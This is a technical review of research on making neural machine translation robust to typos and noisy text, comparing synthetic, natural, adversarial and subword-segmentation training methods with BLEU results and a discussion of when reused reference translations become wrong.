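Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 of the natural German errors by hand to see how they differed from synthetic noise. About 34% were phonetic, such as *Trozdem* for *Trotzdem* ("nevertheless"), which is pronounced the same. Another 32% were omitted letters, as in *erfaren* for *erfahren*. The rest included wrong verb forms, swapped letters and insertions. None of the four kinds of synthetic noise in the experiment omits letters or respells words by sound, so the training noise did not cover about two thirds of this small sample. Belinkov and Bisk also tried correcting the errors with a standard spell-checker.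 Accepting its first suggestion for each error raised Google Translate's score on the misspelled French text from 16.7 to 21.4, compared with 43.3 on clean text, and lowered its score on Czech by a point.

The score of 36.00 for training on natural errors probably overstates the protection. The training and test errors came from the same table, which had fewer than three misspellings per word on average, so the model had probably seen most of the test misspellings and their translations in training. Belinkov and Bisk acknowledge the overlap, but offer as reassurance that the share of test words absent from the training text was about the same for natural errors as for clean text. This also implies that few of the misspellings were new to the model. With synthetic noise, the share of unseen words went up.

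### When synthetic noise does help

Karpukhin and colleagues tested the effect of this overlap by splitting the natural misspellings into separate training and test sets. They report, without figures, that the model then behaved much like one trained on clean text. They suspect that the misspellings varied too little for the model to generalize from them. If so, Belinkov and Bisk's model had mainly learned a list of wrong spellings, which helps with common mistakes but doesn't prepare a model for new ones.

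Karpukhin and colleagues' main result was more encouraging. They used the same talks and languages with a Transformer that also read words letter by letter. They trained it on the mixture of random deletions, insertions, replacements and swaps that left 60% of words unchanged, and used the natural errors only for testing. The table also includes their tests with very few errors, from an earlier version of the paper.

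| Source language | Words misspelled in the test | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| German | 2% | 32.7 | 33.0 |
| German | 10% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| German | 39% | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| French | 0% | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| French | 3% | 37.3 | 38.5 |
| French | 13% | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| French | 54% | 11.5 | 19.4 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.5 | 27.1 |
| Czech | 2% | 26.6 | 26.5 |
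| Czech | 6% | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| Czech | 25% | 16.6 | 18.9 |

At the highest error rates, which are far above what most people produce, noise training recovered 50% of the lost score in German, 28% in French and 21% in Czech. With about one German word in forty misspelled, the gain was only 0.2 points, and in Czech there was none.

Karpukhin and colleagues then removed one kind of noise at a time and tested the German model on the most heavily misspelled text. Without deletions, its score fell from 23.3 to 15.0. Without insertions it fell to 18.8, and without replacements to 20.2, while leaving out swaps made almost no difference. Deletions alone raised the score of the clean-trained model from 12.5 to 17.4, and replacements alone lowered it slightly. (In the tests of a single kind, only 10% of the words had errors, compared with 40% in the full mixture, so the amount of noise may account for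 some of the difference.)

This explains much of the disagreement with Belinkov and Bisk, whose synthetic noise had no deletions or insertions. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that these edits matter because they change the distances between the other letters, so the filters have to work even when letters are in unexpected places. Ebrahimi and colleagues, whose random edits included both, also found some improvement on natural errors.

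The two experiments also used different translation models and added errors differently. Belinkov and Bisk put an error into every word that was long enough and reused the same altered text throughout training, while Karpukhin and colleagues left most words intact and generated new errors on each pass. Nobody seems to have tested these differences separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed. *Findings of the First Shared Task on Machine Translation Robustness* (Li, Michel and colleagues, 2019), which Belinkov co-wrote, cites both results and concludes that synthetic noise does not automatically help with natural noise and may need a specific recipe.

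How well training on random edits works depends partly on how closely they resemble real errors. A single random edit of one of the four kinds could produce 66% of the German misspellings, 55% of the Czech ones and 36% of the French ones. Czech gained less from the training than its 55% would suggest. Most of the Czech misspellings in that 55% were replaced letters, and Karpukhin and colleagues suspect that random replacements imitate real ones poorly. That seems likely, since the Czech learners confused particular pairs of consonants, such as z and s, which a random choice of letter would seldom match.

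The training did not help with Reddit posts. The score rose from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English and fell from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French. Such posts contain few typos but many new words, emoticons and abbreviations. *Catho* for *catholique*, for example, leaves out five letters, so training on single-letter errors is unlikely to prepare a model for it.

### Which errors protect against one another

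Training on one kind of letter error can protect against others more than the French results suggest. In *Robust Neural Machine Translation*, Bergmanis, Stafanovičs and Pinnis (2020) trained Latvian-to-English Transformers on 4.5 million clean sentence pairs plus an altered copy of each. They tested ten kinds of noise, and five are shown here with their BLEU scores.

| Noise added in training | Clean | Swapped letters | Deleted letters | Keyboard typos | No diacritics | No punctuation |
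|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.4 | 19.5 | 19.9 | 19.9 | 9.3 | 16.9 |
| Swapped letters | 22.0 | 21.7 | 21.3 | 20.7 | 12.1 | 17.4 |
| Deleted letters | 21.8 | 20.7 | 21.1 | 20.2 | 12.0 | 17.0 |
| Keyboard typos | 21.7 | 20.9 | 21.0 | 21.2 | 12.8 | 17.2 |
| No diacritics | 21.9 | 20.0 | 20.5 | 20.1 | 21.2 | 17.1 |
| No punctuation | 21.6 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 19.9 | 9.5 | 20.4 |

Training on swapped letters protected against deletions slightly better than training on deletions did. Bergmanis and colleagues therefore dropped deletions from their later experiments as redundant, although Karpukhin and colleagues had found them the most valuable kind of noise. The Latvian test was easier than one on German misspellings by real people. Its noise was synthetic in both training and testing and lowered the ordinary model's score by only about two points, so there was little to regain.

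The protection did not extend far beyond typing errors. Latvians often leave out the marks on letters when they write informally, typing *jura* for *jūra* ("sea"), and this cut the ordinary model's score by more than half. Training on typos recovered about three of the 12 lost points, while training on text without the marks recovered nearly all of them. Different ways of avoiding the marks also needed separate training. Some writers double the long vowel instead, as in *juura*, and a model trained on text without the marks scored 15.6 on such text, compared with 21.2 for a model trained on doubled vowels.

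Training carries over even less between missing letters and grammatical errors. In *Neural Machine Translation of Text from Non-Native Speakers*, Anastasopoulos, Lui and colleagues (2018) put one error into each English sentence and translated into Spanish. Adding sentences with a missing letter to the clean training text raised the score on missing letters by 1.8 BLEU, but changed the scores on wrong articles, prepositions, noun numbers and verb forms by at most 0.2. Training on nouns with the wrong number, such as "226 vote", raised the score on that error by 1.7 and lowered the score on missing letters by 0.2. A mixture of all five kinds raised the scores on these two errors by 1.3 each and left those on prepositions and verb forms practically unchanged. The mixture also helped with sentences written by learners of English, by 1.4 BLEU according to the paper's text but only 0.6 according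 to its table.

Changes to letters and changes to whole words overlap a little. Pan, Supryadi and Xiong (2023), in *Is Robustness Transferable across Languages in Multilingual Neural Machine Translation?*, altered a tenth of the words in each English sentence, either by editing their letters or by deleting, swapping, inserting or replacing whole words. These are the BLEU scores for English to French:

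| Training noise | Clean | Letter noise | Word noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.1 | 28.0 | 31.3 |
| Letters | 42.1 | 38.8 | 31.7 |
| Words | 41.6 | 30.5 | 35.9 |
| Both | 42.1 | 37.4 | 35.8 |

Training on letter noise raised scores by 10.8 points on letter noise but only 0.4 on word noise. Training on word noise raised them by 4.6 points on word noise and 2.5 on letter noise. Training on a mixture of the two kept nearly all of both gains, so a developer loses little by including both of these kinds.

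The same experiment tested whether protection carries over from one language to another. Pan and colleagues trained a single model to translate French, German, Spanish and Italian into English and added letter noise only to the French. The score rose by 13.7 points on noisy French and by 2.4 to 3.5 points on the other three languages. In a second model, which combined French with Japanese, Arabic and Chinese, letter noise in the French raised the score by 2.5 points on Arabic and by less than one point on Japanese and Chinese. Word noise carried over more evenly, with gains of 2.6 to 3.0 points on all three. This seems plausible, since misspelled French words have little in common with misspelled Chinese ones, whereas a missing word is a similar problem in any language.

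Newer work mostly confirms the value of matching the training noise to the errors expected in use. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four widely used pre-trained translation models on sentences with one grammatical error each. Before fine-tuning, wrong articles lowered the COMET score of NLLB, a model for over 200 languages, by 0.74 points for English to Spanish. After training on such errors, the difference was 0.01. In the other models, fine-tuning on clean sentences from the same source closed much less of the gap. For M2M100, it reduced the gap from 1.15 to 0.99, while training on the errors reduced it to 0.03. The vector of an ungrammatical word also moved closer to that of the correct form as it passed through the encoder's layers. The main results come from testing on the same kind of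 error used in training, so they don't show how far the protection extends to other kinds.

Realistic noise also gives better protection against background noise in speech. *NOPE-HYPE* (2026) compared several kinds of background noise in training for two speech models, Whisper and SeamlessM4T, with 50 hours of English-Hindi data in each case. Pink noise, a hiss that is weaker at high frequencies, protected better than Gaussian noise, an ordinary random hiss. Recordings of real surroundings protected better than both, and a detailed simulation of those surroundings did about as well as the recordings. The result resembles the one for misspellings in Czech, where random replacement letters were a poor substitute for the errors that people make.

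### The cost on clean text

Noise training can make translations of ordinary text worse. The largest losses occurred in Belinkov and Bisk's experiment, where training on natural errors lowered scores on clean text by 13.8 BLEU in French, 9.0 in German and 8.0 in Czech. Much of this loss probably occurred because the program misspelled a listed word every time it appeared, so the model was almost never trained on the correct spelling of about 40% of the French training text. Training on the three-way mixture, in which many of those words appeared in other forms, reduced the French score by 5.6 points.

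Keeping the clean sentences in the training data prevents most of the drop in score on clean text. When Anastasopoulos and colleagues trained only on sentences with errors, the score fell by 1.8 to 2.6 BLEU, depending on the kind of error. When they combined the same sentences with the clean originals, it fell by 0.1 to 0.5. Leaving most words intact has a similar effect. Karpukhin and colleagues measured changes on clean text ranging from a loss of 0.7 points to a gain of 0.3.

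With more training data, adding noise does not lower scores on clean text. Bergmanis and colleagues trained larger systems on 22 to 45 million sentence pairs, plus a second copy of the data containing seven kinds of noise (six for Estonian and Lithuanian). Scores on clean text rose by 0.1 to 0.4 points in all three languages, and the Latvian system's score on text without diacritics rose from 10.8 to 18.8. The second copy doubles the amount of training data, so the main remaining drawback is the extra computing time. Fine-tuning on noisy text can also improve translation of clean text. Issam and colleagues found that M2M100 scored 77.5 on clean sentences after training on wrong prepositions and 77.1 after training on the correct versions. They attribute the difference to regularization, meaning that the errors keep the model from fitting its training sentences too closely.

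### Do searched changes protect more widely?

Two comparisons from 2021 give little support for the idea that training on the most harmful changes protects a model more broadly than training on random noise. Broader protection might be expected because the search for harmful changes targets the model's weak points instead of imitating one kind of error.

Takase and Kiyono (2021), in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training*, compared several methods on 4.5 million English-German sentence pairs. The adversarial method moved each word's vector a short distance in the direction that raised the loss. The simpler methods were random replacement, which swapped random words for other words, and word dropout, which blanked out the vectors of random words. For a large Transformer, the average score on clean text was 26.9 BLEU with none of these methods, 27.3 with adversarial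 training, 27.5 with word dropout and 27.6 with random replacement. Adversarial training ran at a third of the speed, and Takase and Kiyono estimated that one run would cost about $1,800 in rented computing.

They then replaced 10% of the words in the test sentences with random ones. The ordinary model scored 17.8, the adversarial one 18.1 and the one trained on random replacements 18.9. A model trained on sentences whose words had been replaced by ones with similar vectors did far better, at 23.1, even though the test replacements were random, and the paper does not explain why.

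Adversarial training had an advantage with little data. Trained on 160,000 sentence pairs, it reached 36.1 BLEU, compared with 35.5 to 35.6 for the simple methods after the same number of steps. But the simple methods can run twice as many steps in about the same time, and a combination of similar-word replacement and word dropout then reached 36.2.

Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant (2021), in *Masked Adversarial Generation for Neural Machine Translation*, object that earlier studies did not compare adversarial training with random replacement, or with an ordinary model trained on larger batches. Training on both a clean and an altered version of each sentence doubles the number of examples per update, which may itself help. They also could not reproduce the gains that Cheng and colleagues reported for doubly adversarial training on the standard English-German test, even after corresponding with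 the author.

Their own method, MAG, trains a small language model alongside the translator. The language model learns to produce replacement words that are probable in context but raise the translator's loss. Training took about 1.5 times as long with MAG and 3.5 times as long with their version of the doubly adversarial method. To measure stability under random letter errors, they used BLEU to compare each model's translation of a noisy sentence with its translation of the clean one.

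| Training method | Clean text, 32,000 subwords | Stability, 32,000 subwords | Clean text, 40,000 subwords | Stability, 40,000 subwords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 26.1 | 28.3 | 26.3 | 27.8 |
| Ordinary, doubled batch | 26.7 | 27.4 | 26.4 | 27.0 |
| Random replacement | 26.4 | 29.6 | 26.7 | 30.9 |
| MAG | 26.8 | 31.4 | 26.7 | 31.5 |

Both replacement methods improved stability under letter errors although they had changed only subwords in training, so protection carried over modestly. MAG, the learned search, beat random replacement by 1.8 points with the smaller vocabulary and 0.6 with the larger one. Doubling the batch did not improve stability, though it accounted for most of the gain on clean text with the smaller vocabulary. On a separate test set with many naturally noisy sentences, MAG scored 19.9 BLEU and random replacement 19.0, both with the larger vocabulary. An ordinary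 model with a doubled batch scored 19.4, so random replacement gave no protection there and MAG gave half a point.

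## Why does the training need a correct translation of each altered sentence?

Adversarial training teaches a model to translate an altered sentence as whatever translation the developer pairs with it. If that translation is wrong, the model learns a mistake. Youbi Idrissi and Clinchant describe the usual practice as adding noise to the source text "while keeping the same reference". This is safe for most typos, because readers still understand what the writer meant. It fails when the change produces another word or a sentence with a different meaning.

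### Where the gold translation enters

The training uses the gold translation y in the loss on the altered sentence, in the search for the alteration, and in the target prefix.

The loss on the altered sentence x' is −log P(y | x'), where y is the translation used in training. Every update that lowers this loss makes y more probable as a translation of x', whether or not y is correct for x'. If the alteration has changed the meaning so that y is no longer correct, lowering the loss makes the model worse.

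The search for an altered sentence needs the correct translation, y, because it looks for the change that makes y least probable. Cheng and colleagues follow the gradient of −log P(y | x), where x is the source sentence. Michel and colleagues add up log(1 − p) over the words of y, where p is the probability of each word given the correct words before it. This sum can't rise above zero, so the search gains little from a word that the model already gets wrong and does better to damage several words. For example, pushing a word's probability from 0.01 down to 0.0001 raises the cross-entropy loss by 4.6 but raises this sum by only 0.01.

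With either formula, the loss can be high because the model translated x' badly, or because it translated x' well but x' no longer means the same as x. If a change turned the Finnish for "probable" into the Finnish for "improbable", even a perfect translator would give "probable" a tiny probability, so the loss would jump and the search would rank this change near the top. The problem should grow as training succeeds, because once a model handles typos well, changes of meaning are among the few that still raise its loss.

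The target prefix also comes from y. When y does not fit x', the decoder receives contradictory information. Suppose the source now has "she" but the gold translation still has "he". Later in the sentence, the decoder has to predict "his" with "he" in its prefix and "she" in the source. The easiest way to lower the loss is to rely on the prefix and give the source less weight, which is bad for translation. AdvGen alters the prefix too, but it still needs y, both to make the altered prefix and as the output the model is trained to predict.

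### When the reused translation is wrong

Reusing y assumes that x and x' have the same correct translations. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) call this the label-preserving assumption in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*. The number of changed letters does not reliably show whether it holds. French readers will recognise *Puorquoi* as *Pourquoi* ("why"), although two letters are swapped. But changing one letter of the German *nacht* ("night") gives *nackt* ("naked"). Ebrahimi and colleagues use this example to justify their rule against producing real words.

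The effect of a wrong translation follows from the loss. Suppose a program alters sentences without looking at their translations. Several originals can then turn into the same x', and the training data will contain translations of all of them. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, so with enough data and capacity the model learns:

P(y | x') = the sum, over all originals x, of P(x | x') × P(y | x)

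Here P(x | x') is the share of x' cases that started as x. It depends on how common x is and how often the program turns it into x'. The model's output is therefore an average over every sentence that could have produced x'.

Imagine a lower-cased training text (German otherwise capitalises nouns) with 900 cases of "nacht" and 50 of "nackt". A program changes 10% of the "nacht" into "nackt" and keeps the translations. The text now has 140 cases of "nackt", and the translation has "night" in 90 of them. If the model gives "night" a probability of p and "naked" the rest, the total loss on this word is

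−90 log p − 50 log(1 − p)

which is lowest at p = 90/140, or 64%. The model will now translate "nackt" as "night" even for writers who meant "naked". If the program changes only 1% of the "nacht", the share is 9 out of 59, or 15%. "Naked" remains the most probable translation, though the model is less sure of it than before.

| Share of "nacht" changed to "nackt" | Probability of "night" for "nackt", altered text only | The same, with a clean copy of the text added |
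|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 15% | 8% |
| 5.6% | 50% | 33% |
| 10% | 64% | 47% |

The last column shows why it helps to keep the clean sentences. Each sentence then occurs once as written and once after the program has processed it, so "nackt" has 100 correct cases instead of 50. At a rate of 10%, this is just enough to keep "naked" the most common translation of "nackt".

These calculations ignore the rest of the sentence, which usually shows which word was meant. *In der nackt* can hardly mean anything but "in the night", and a model that reads the whole sentence can learn this. So the harm is mostly limited to sentences that make sense with either word.

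Random typos will also seldom make the reused translation wrong. With an alphabet of 26 letters, only one of the 125 ways to replace one letter of "nacht" gives "nackt". A program that replaced a random letter in every tenth "nacht" would, on average, produce "nackt" less than once in the 900 cases. But a gradient search that found "nackt" to be the most damaging replacement would choose it every time. Reusing the translation is therefore safest with random errors and riskiest with a search that may produce any word.

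The average can be right. If German writers typed "nackt" for one "nacht" in ten, "night" would be the better guess when the rest of the sentence gave no clue. The model goes wrong when the training noise turns one word into another much more often than writers do.

Ordinary training data also contains wrong translations. *How to Learn in a Noisy World?* (Meng, Wu and Monz, 2024) identifies pairs whose sentences differ in meaning as the main noise in parallel text collected from the web, and finds that the usual filters do little against it. A stray mismatched pair probably does less harm than a program that repeatedly makes the same substitution, because the model learns the repeated error.

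### He and she

Some changes that look harmless require a different translation. Cheng and colleagues open their paper with a Chinese sentence that their Transformer translated as "he is a handicapped person, my daughter is in good health". When they replaced the character for "he" with the one for "she", the output became "one of her handicapped people, my daughter is in good health". They present this as a minor change that worsens the translation and reveals gender bias.

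The second output is certainly bad, so the example shows that the model is fragile, but the altered sentence and the original translation do not make a good training pair. The correct translation now begins with "she is", so reusing the original translation would train the model to translate "she" as "he".

The rarer pronoun would suffer most. Suppose a text has 800 sentences with "he" and 200 with "she" that are otherwise alike, and a program swaps the pronoun in a tenth of each. The character for "she" then occurs 260 times, and in 80 of these cases (31%) the translation has "he". The character for "he" occurs 740 times, and only 20 of the translations (3%) have "she". (The counts are again invented.)

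The swap can also be a real typo, because both characters are pronounced *tā* and people who type Chinese by sound sometimes pick the wrong one. The right translation then depends on which character the writer meant, and nothing in this sentence shows which one that was.

### How often does the meaning change?

Michel and colleagues proposed a test for whether a change exposes a fault in the model or merely alters the sentence. They point out that without such a test, "he's very friendly" would count as a valid alteration of "he's very adversarial". Their criterion compares the damage to the source sentence with the damage to the translation. An attack succeeds if

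s + d > 1

where s is the similarity between the original and the altered source sentence, from 0 to 1, and d is the share of its score that the translation loses. If a translation's score falls from 0.50 to 0.35, d is 0.30. With a source similarity of 0.85, the sum is 1.15 and the attack succeeds. With a similarity of 0.60, the sum is 0.90, which means that the source sentence changed more than the translation suffered. When the translation's score goes up, d counts as zero.

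The criterion requires a measure of similarity, so people rated pairs of sentences from 0 to 5. A pair got 0 if the meanings were completely different or one sentence was meaningless, 3 if only details differed, 4 if the meanings were essentially equal but some expressions were unnatural, and 5 if the meanings were essentially equal and both sentences were well formed. The French sample had 900 pairs of original and altered sentences, and the English sample had 1,200 pairs of references and translations. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided when they disagreed.

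The automatic measure chrF agreed with the ratings better than BLEU or METEOR did. Its correlation was 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for BLEU, and 0.44 and 0.48 for METEOR, which recognises synonyms. Michel and colleagues therefore used chrF for both halves of the criterion.

They then altered three words per sentence under three rules. Under the first, the gradient search could use any word in the vocabulary. In one French sentence meaning "Why do this?", it replaced *Pourquoi* ("why") with *construisant* ("building"). The nearest-neighbour rule limited the search to the ten words with the closest vectors, and the replacement was *interrogez* ("interrogate"). The letter-swap rule only allowed exchanging letters within the word, which gave *Puorquoi*. The table shows the results for German and a word-based model.

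| Permitted replacements | Source similarity (s) | Loss in translation (d) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.98 |
| Ten nearest neighbours | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Letter swaps | 0.84 | 0.25 | 1.09 |

Letter swaps damaged the translation almost as much as unrestricted replacement did, but changed the source much less. They were the only kind of change whose average exceeded 1 for every language and model in the study.

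chrF has weaknesses that favour this result. It rates a word with two letters swapped as similar to the original because the word keeps many of its letter sequences, while a perfect synonym may share none. When Michel and colleagues checked with METEOR, nearest neighbours preserved the source better than letter swaps did in Czech and German, but not in French. The agreement between chrF and the human ratings was also weakest for letter swaps, at 0.38.

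One of their examples shows how rough the measure is for short sentences. *C'était en Juillet 1969* became *C'étiat en Jiullet 1969*, which any French reader would understand, but the similarity was only 0.54. The translation lost the word "July", but its chrF score did not fall.

Wu and colleagues measured the problem more directly for attacks that try to add a particular word to a translation or remove one. They attacked an English-to-Chinese Transformer on 1,418 news sentences and used a bilingual dictionary to check whether the attack had also added or deleted the corresponding English word. One attack was meant to make the Chinese for "sleep" appear, and it did so by adding "sleeping" to the English sentence. Another removed the Chinese for "work" by deleting "working". Both translations were correct, but the usual scoring counts them as errors.

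Between 25% and 44% of the apparent successes were invalid in this way when the attack tried to insert a word, and between 61% and 68% when it tried to remove one. One method, Targeted Flips, seemed to succeed on 46% of sentences, but only on about 15% after the invalid cases are excluded. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary adversarial training, because the simplest way to remove a word from a translation is to remove it from the source. They still show how readily an unconstrained search breaks the assumption. To prevent this, Wu and colleagues forbid changes to the word in question, so that a dictionary can serve as the check instead of a reference translation.

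### What wrong pairs do to the model

In their training experiment, Michel and colleagues compared α at 1.0 (altered sentences only) with α at 0.5. They also compared the two extremes, unrestricted replacement and letter swaps. The table shows the chrF scores for German to English, and the last column shows the share of the score each model lost under a letter-swap attack.

| Changes in training | α | chrF on clean text | Loss under letter swaps |
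|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.30 | 25% |
| Any word | 1.0 | 46.15 | 26% |
| Letter swaps | 1.0 | 48.85 | 17% |
| Any word | 0.5 | 48.60 | 27% |
| Letter swaps | 0.5 | 49.14 | 20% |

When replacements were unrestricted, training on the clean sentences as well reduced the drop in score on clean text from 3.15 points to 0.70. Czech and French followed the same pattern, except that letter swaps at α = 0.5 slightly raised the clean-text score in both. The recovery at α = 0.5 is expected from the nacht/nackt table, since the clean copies outweigh many of the wrong pairs.

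The attack in the last column used only letter swaps, which favoured the model trained on letter swaps. The experiment shows that unrestricted replacement did not protect against typos, but it did not test whether it protected against replaced words. Testing that fairly would require writing new reference translations for the altered sentences.

Wrong translations may not be the only reason for the difference on clean text. A word-based model replaces every word outside its vocabulary with the same marker. The letter swaps always produced such words, so *Puorquoi* became a gap in the sentence. Training on gaps trains the model to predict from context, and Michel and colleagues compare training on altered sentences alone to word dropout. An unrestricted replacement puts a misleading word in the gap. In the formula, averaging over possible originals affects only the marker when letters are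 swapped, but it affects the translations of real words when replacements are unrestricted.

Training on letter swaps is mostly harmless to clean translation, but a later test found small losses. Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, trained Transformers on letter swaps, and the average score on clean text fell from 42.7 to 42.5 BLEU for Chinese to English and from 27.9 to 27.5 for English to German. On English social media text with real errors, translated into French, the score rose from 35.0 to 35.6.

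### Changes that keep the translation correct

The most common safeguard is to allow only changes that produce non-words. Michel and colleagues swap two neighbouring letters in the middle of a word if it has more than three letters, and repeat this until the result is outside the vocabulary. If this fails or the word is too short, they repeat the word's last letter as often as necessary, so "the" might become "theee".

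The rule limits the averaging to non-words, which can still have more than one possible original. Dropping a letter turns both "nacht" and "nackt" into "nact". With the invented counts and equal rates of error, 900 of every 950 cases of "nact" would come from "nacht", and the model would learn to give "night" a probability of 95%. But "nact" does not occur in correct text, so the translation of "nackt" is unaffected.

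The drawback is that the rule excludes from training all the mistakes people make that result in real words, such as "weak" for "week". A developer who wants to cover such errors has to accept some risk that an altered sentence won't match its translation, and can limit that risk by keeping the errors about as rare as they are in real text.

The nearest-neighbour rule protects meaning less well when whole words are replaced, because words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors, and opposites often occur in similar contexts. Lai and colleagues suspect that replacing words with their neighbours sometimes reverses a sentence's meaning. Michel and colleagues did not train a model under this rule, so its effect on clean text is unknown.

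The language model that Cheng and colleagues use to propose replacements has a similar weakness, since "she" fits almost anywhere that "he" does.

Lai and colleagues take the opposite approach and change the translation along with the source. Their program replaces a fifth of the phrases in a sentence, in four steps for each phrase:

1. A language model proposes a new phrase for the source sentence.
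2. An alignment program finds the matching phrase in the gold translation.
3. The program removes that phrase from the translation.
4. A second language model, trained on pairs of sentences, fills the gap after reading the new source sentence.

In one of their Chinese sentences, the verb "support" became "oppose", and the English changed from "we resolutely support measures" to "we resolutely oppose measures". When the program replaced a Chinese word for "good" with a synonym, the English "satisfactory" did not change. The method raised the score on the social media text from 35.0 to 36.4, more than twice the gain from letter swaps. It also raised the average score on clean Chinese-to-English text from 42.7 to 43.5.

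This solves the problem for words that have a meaning of their own, but it adds a risk, because a model now writes part of the gold translation and nobody checks that part. The method also doesn't help with typos, where the translation should stay the same.

### New segmentations of the same text

Training can also vary the model's input without changing any letters. Kudo (2018), in *Subword Regularization*, observed that one vocabulary can usually divide a sentence in many ways. For example, "Hello World" can be *Hell/o/World*, *H/ello/World* or *He/llo/World*. Each version spells the same two words but gives the model a different sequence of units. Kudo's method picks a segmentation at random every time a sentence comes up in training.

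Since x and x' are the same text, the assumption behind the reused translation always holds. Kudo also points out that noise such as scrambled letters overwrites the original, so developers can apply it only to the source. Otherwise, the model would learn to write misspelled translations. Joining the pieces of a segmentation restores the text, so the method can also vary y and its prefix.

To choose among segmentations, Kudo gives each piece a probability based on how often it occurs, then multiplies the probabilities of the pieces in each segmentation. The program raises this product to a power below 1, which makes the choice more even. Suppose a word has two segmentations with probabilities of 0.008 and 0.001. Without the adjustment, the program would pick the first 89% of the time. With a power of 0.1, it picks the first 55% of the time. A completely even choice worked worse, especially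 when the program could choose from all possible segmentations.

For English to Vietnamese, with 133,000 sentence pairs, the method raised the BLEU score from 25.5 to 26.0 when Kudo varied only the source, to 26.1 when he varied only the target, and to 27.7 when he varied both. Gains were smaller on larger data sets, and there was practically no gain for English to Czech, with 15 million pairs. The method helped more on text unlike the training data. For example, an English-to-German model's score on patents rose from 15.6 to 25.8.

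The BPE-dropout method of Provilkov and colleagues has much the same effect with an ordinary BPE vocabulary. While segmenting a word, the program skips each possible merge with a probability of 10%. In their example, "unrelated" is normally a single unit but may be split into *un/rel/ated* or *un/relat/ed*. When the model is in use, the program applies all the merges as usual.

Models trained with BPE-dropout handled typos better without having seen any in training. Provilkov and colleagues misspelled one word in ten in the test sentences by deleting, inserting or replacing a letter. For German to English, BPE-dropout raised the score on this text from 29.7 to 32.0 and the score on clean text from 32.7 to 34.2. The model kept 94% of its clean score, while the ordinary model kept 91%. Across four comparisons, the gains on misspelled text ranged from 1.6 to 2.3 points. This fits the explanation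 that typos do harm by breaking words into unfamiliar pieces, since models trained with BPE-dropout had learned to translate words from their pieces.

Even with correct translations, varying the target side did not always help. With 16 million English-French pairs, dropout on the source alone raised the score on clean text from 34.4 to 34.8, while dropout on both sides lowered it to 33.7.

Park, Sung and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation*, added the gradient search. For a random selection of words, their program considers the possible segmentations, averages the vectors of the pieces in each, and uses the straight-line estimate to find the segmentation that should raise the loss on y most. This is full adversarial training, but the search needs no limit to preserve the meaning, because no segmentation changes it.

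In one of their French sentences, *fenêtres* ("windows") had become *fenêpres* and *taille* ("size") had become *taile*. The ordinary model produced "Small chicks, a dehumanizing carve", and the model trained on random segmentations "Small fentress, a dehumanizing tail". The one trained on the worst segmentations produced "Small windows, a dehumanizing size". These are the BLEU scores for French to English with increasing numbers of typos:

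| Share of words with a typo | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 37.9 | 30.7 | 20.3 | 11.4 |
| Random segmentations | 38.1 | 33.2 | 23.3 | 14.7 |
| Worst segmentations | 38.5 | 34.8 | 28.7 | 21.8 |

At the more realistic rate of 10%, random segmentation alone brought most of the gain, and the search added 1.6 points. On French comments from Reddit, the search scored higher than random segmentation on one test set (30.2 against 29.3) and slightly lower on the other (27.2 against 27.6), but both methods beat ordinary training on each set. Park and colleagues did not compare their method with training on actual typos, so it is unclear how much of the protection from such training their method can replace. It offers little protection against real-word errors such as "weak" for "week".

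## What if the noisy text never had a clean original?

A developer can reuse a translation only if someone has already translated a clean version of the sentence. Real posts, chats and reviews, such as "Im lateraly cryign and shakigm rn" from Reddit, have no clean version. The noisy sentence x' exists, but the clean sentence x and its translation y do not, so people have to translate x' itself.

This costs far more than inserting errors into clean text and yields far less data, but the errors are the ones people make, in natural proportions. Because the translator reads the noisy sentence, there is also no need to assume that an alteration left the meaning unchanged. The translation is correct as long as the translator understood the writer.

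### Reddit comments with human translations

In *MTNT*, Michel and Neubig (2018) created a corpus of this kind because they knew of no public one. They collected Reddit comments in English, French and Japanese, and discarded those that contained links, came from bots or were in another language. To find the noisy ones, they compared the rest with millions of clean sentences like those used to train translation models. An English or French comment had to contain at least one word that never occurred in the clean text. In all three languages, a comment also had to have at least one line that was less probable than 99% of the clean sentences, according to a language model trained on the clean text. After removing extreme cases such as pictures made of characters, they drew 15,000 comments per language at random and sent them to a translation company.

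This procedure finds unusual text, which is often spelled correctly. The English test set has about 2.2 spelling errors per 100 words, ten times as many as a standard news test set but far fewer than most experiments with synthetic noise use. A comment can also be improbable because of its names, slang or subject. *Naver Labs Europe's Systems for the WMT19 Machine Translation Robustness Task* (2019) lists difficulties including the names of celebrities and politicians, English words in Japanese sentences, formatting marks, and Reddit jargon such as "upvote".

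The translations varied in quality, and Michel and Neubig suspect that such text is hard even for people to translate. They removed poor translations from the test sets by hand, leaving about 1,000 sentence pairs for each direction, but checked the training sets less closely. Some of the "gold" translations used in training may therefore be wrong.

The training sets are small compared with the 2.2 million ordinary pairs the French models were first trained on. Michel and Neubig then fine-tuned each model with a single pass over the Reddit data. The table gives BLEU scores on the Reddit test sets.

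| Direction | Reddit training pairs | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to French | 36,058 | 21.8 | 29.7 |
| French to English | 19,161 | 23.3 | 30.3 |
| English to Japanese | 5,775 | 9.0 | 12.5 |
| Japanese to English | 6,506 | 6.7 | 9.8 |

A gain of seven or eight points from so few pairs is large, but part of it probably came from a change in style, so it does not show that the models had learned to cope with errors. Before fine-tuning, their translations were too formal for Reddit. The English output had too few contractions such as "don't" and "I'm", and the French output used *tu*, the informal "you", too rarely. Fine-tuning can correct this quickly.

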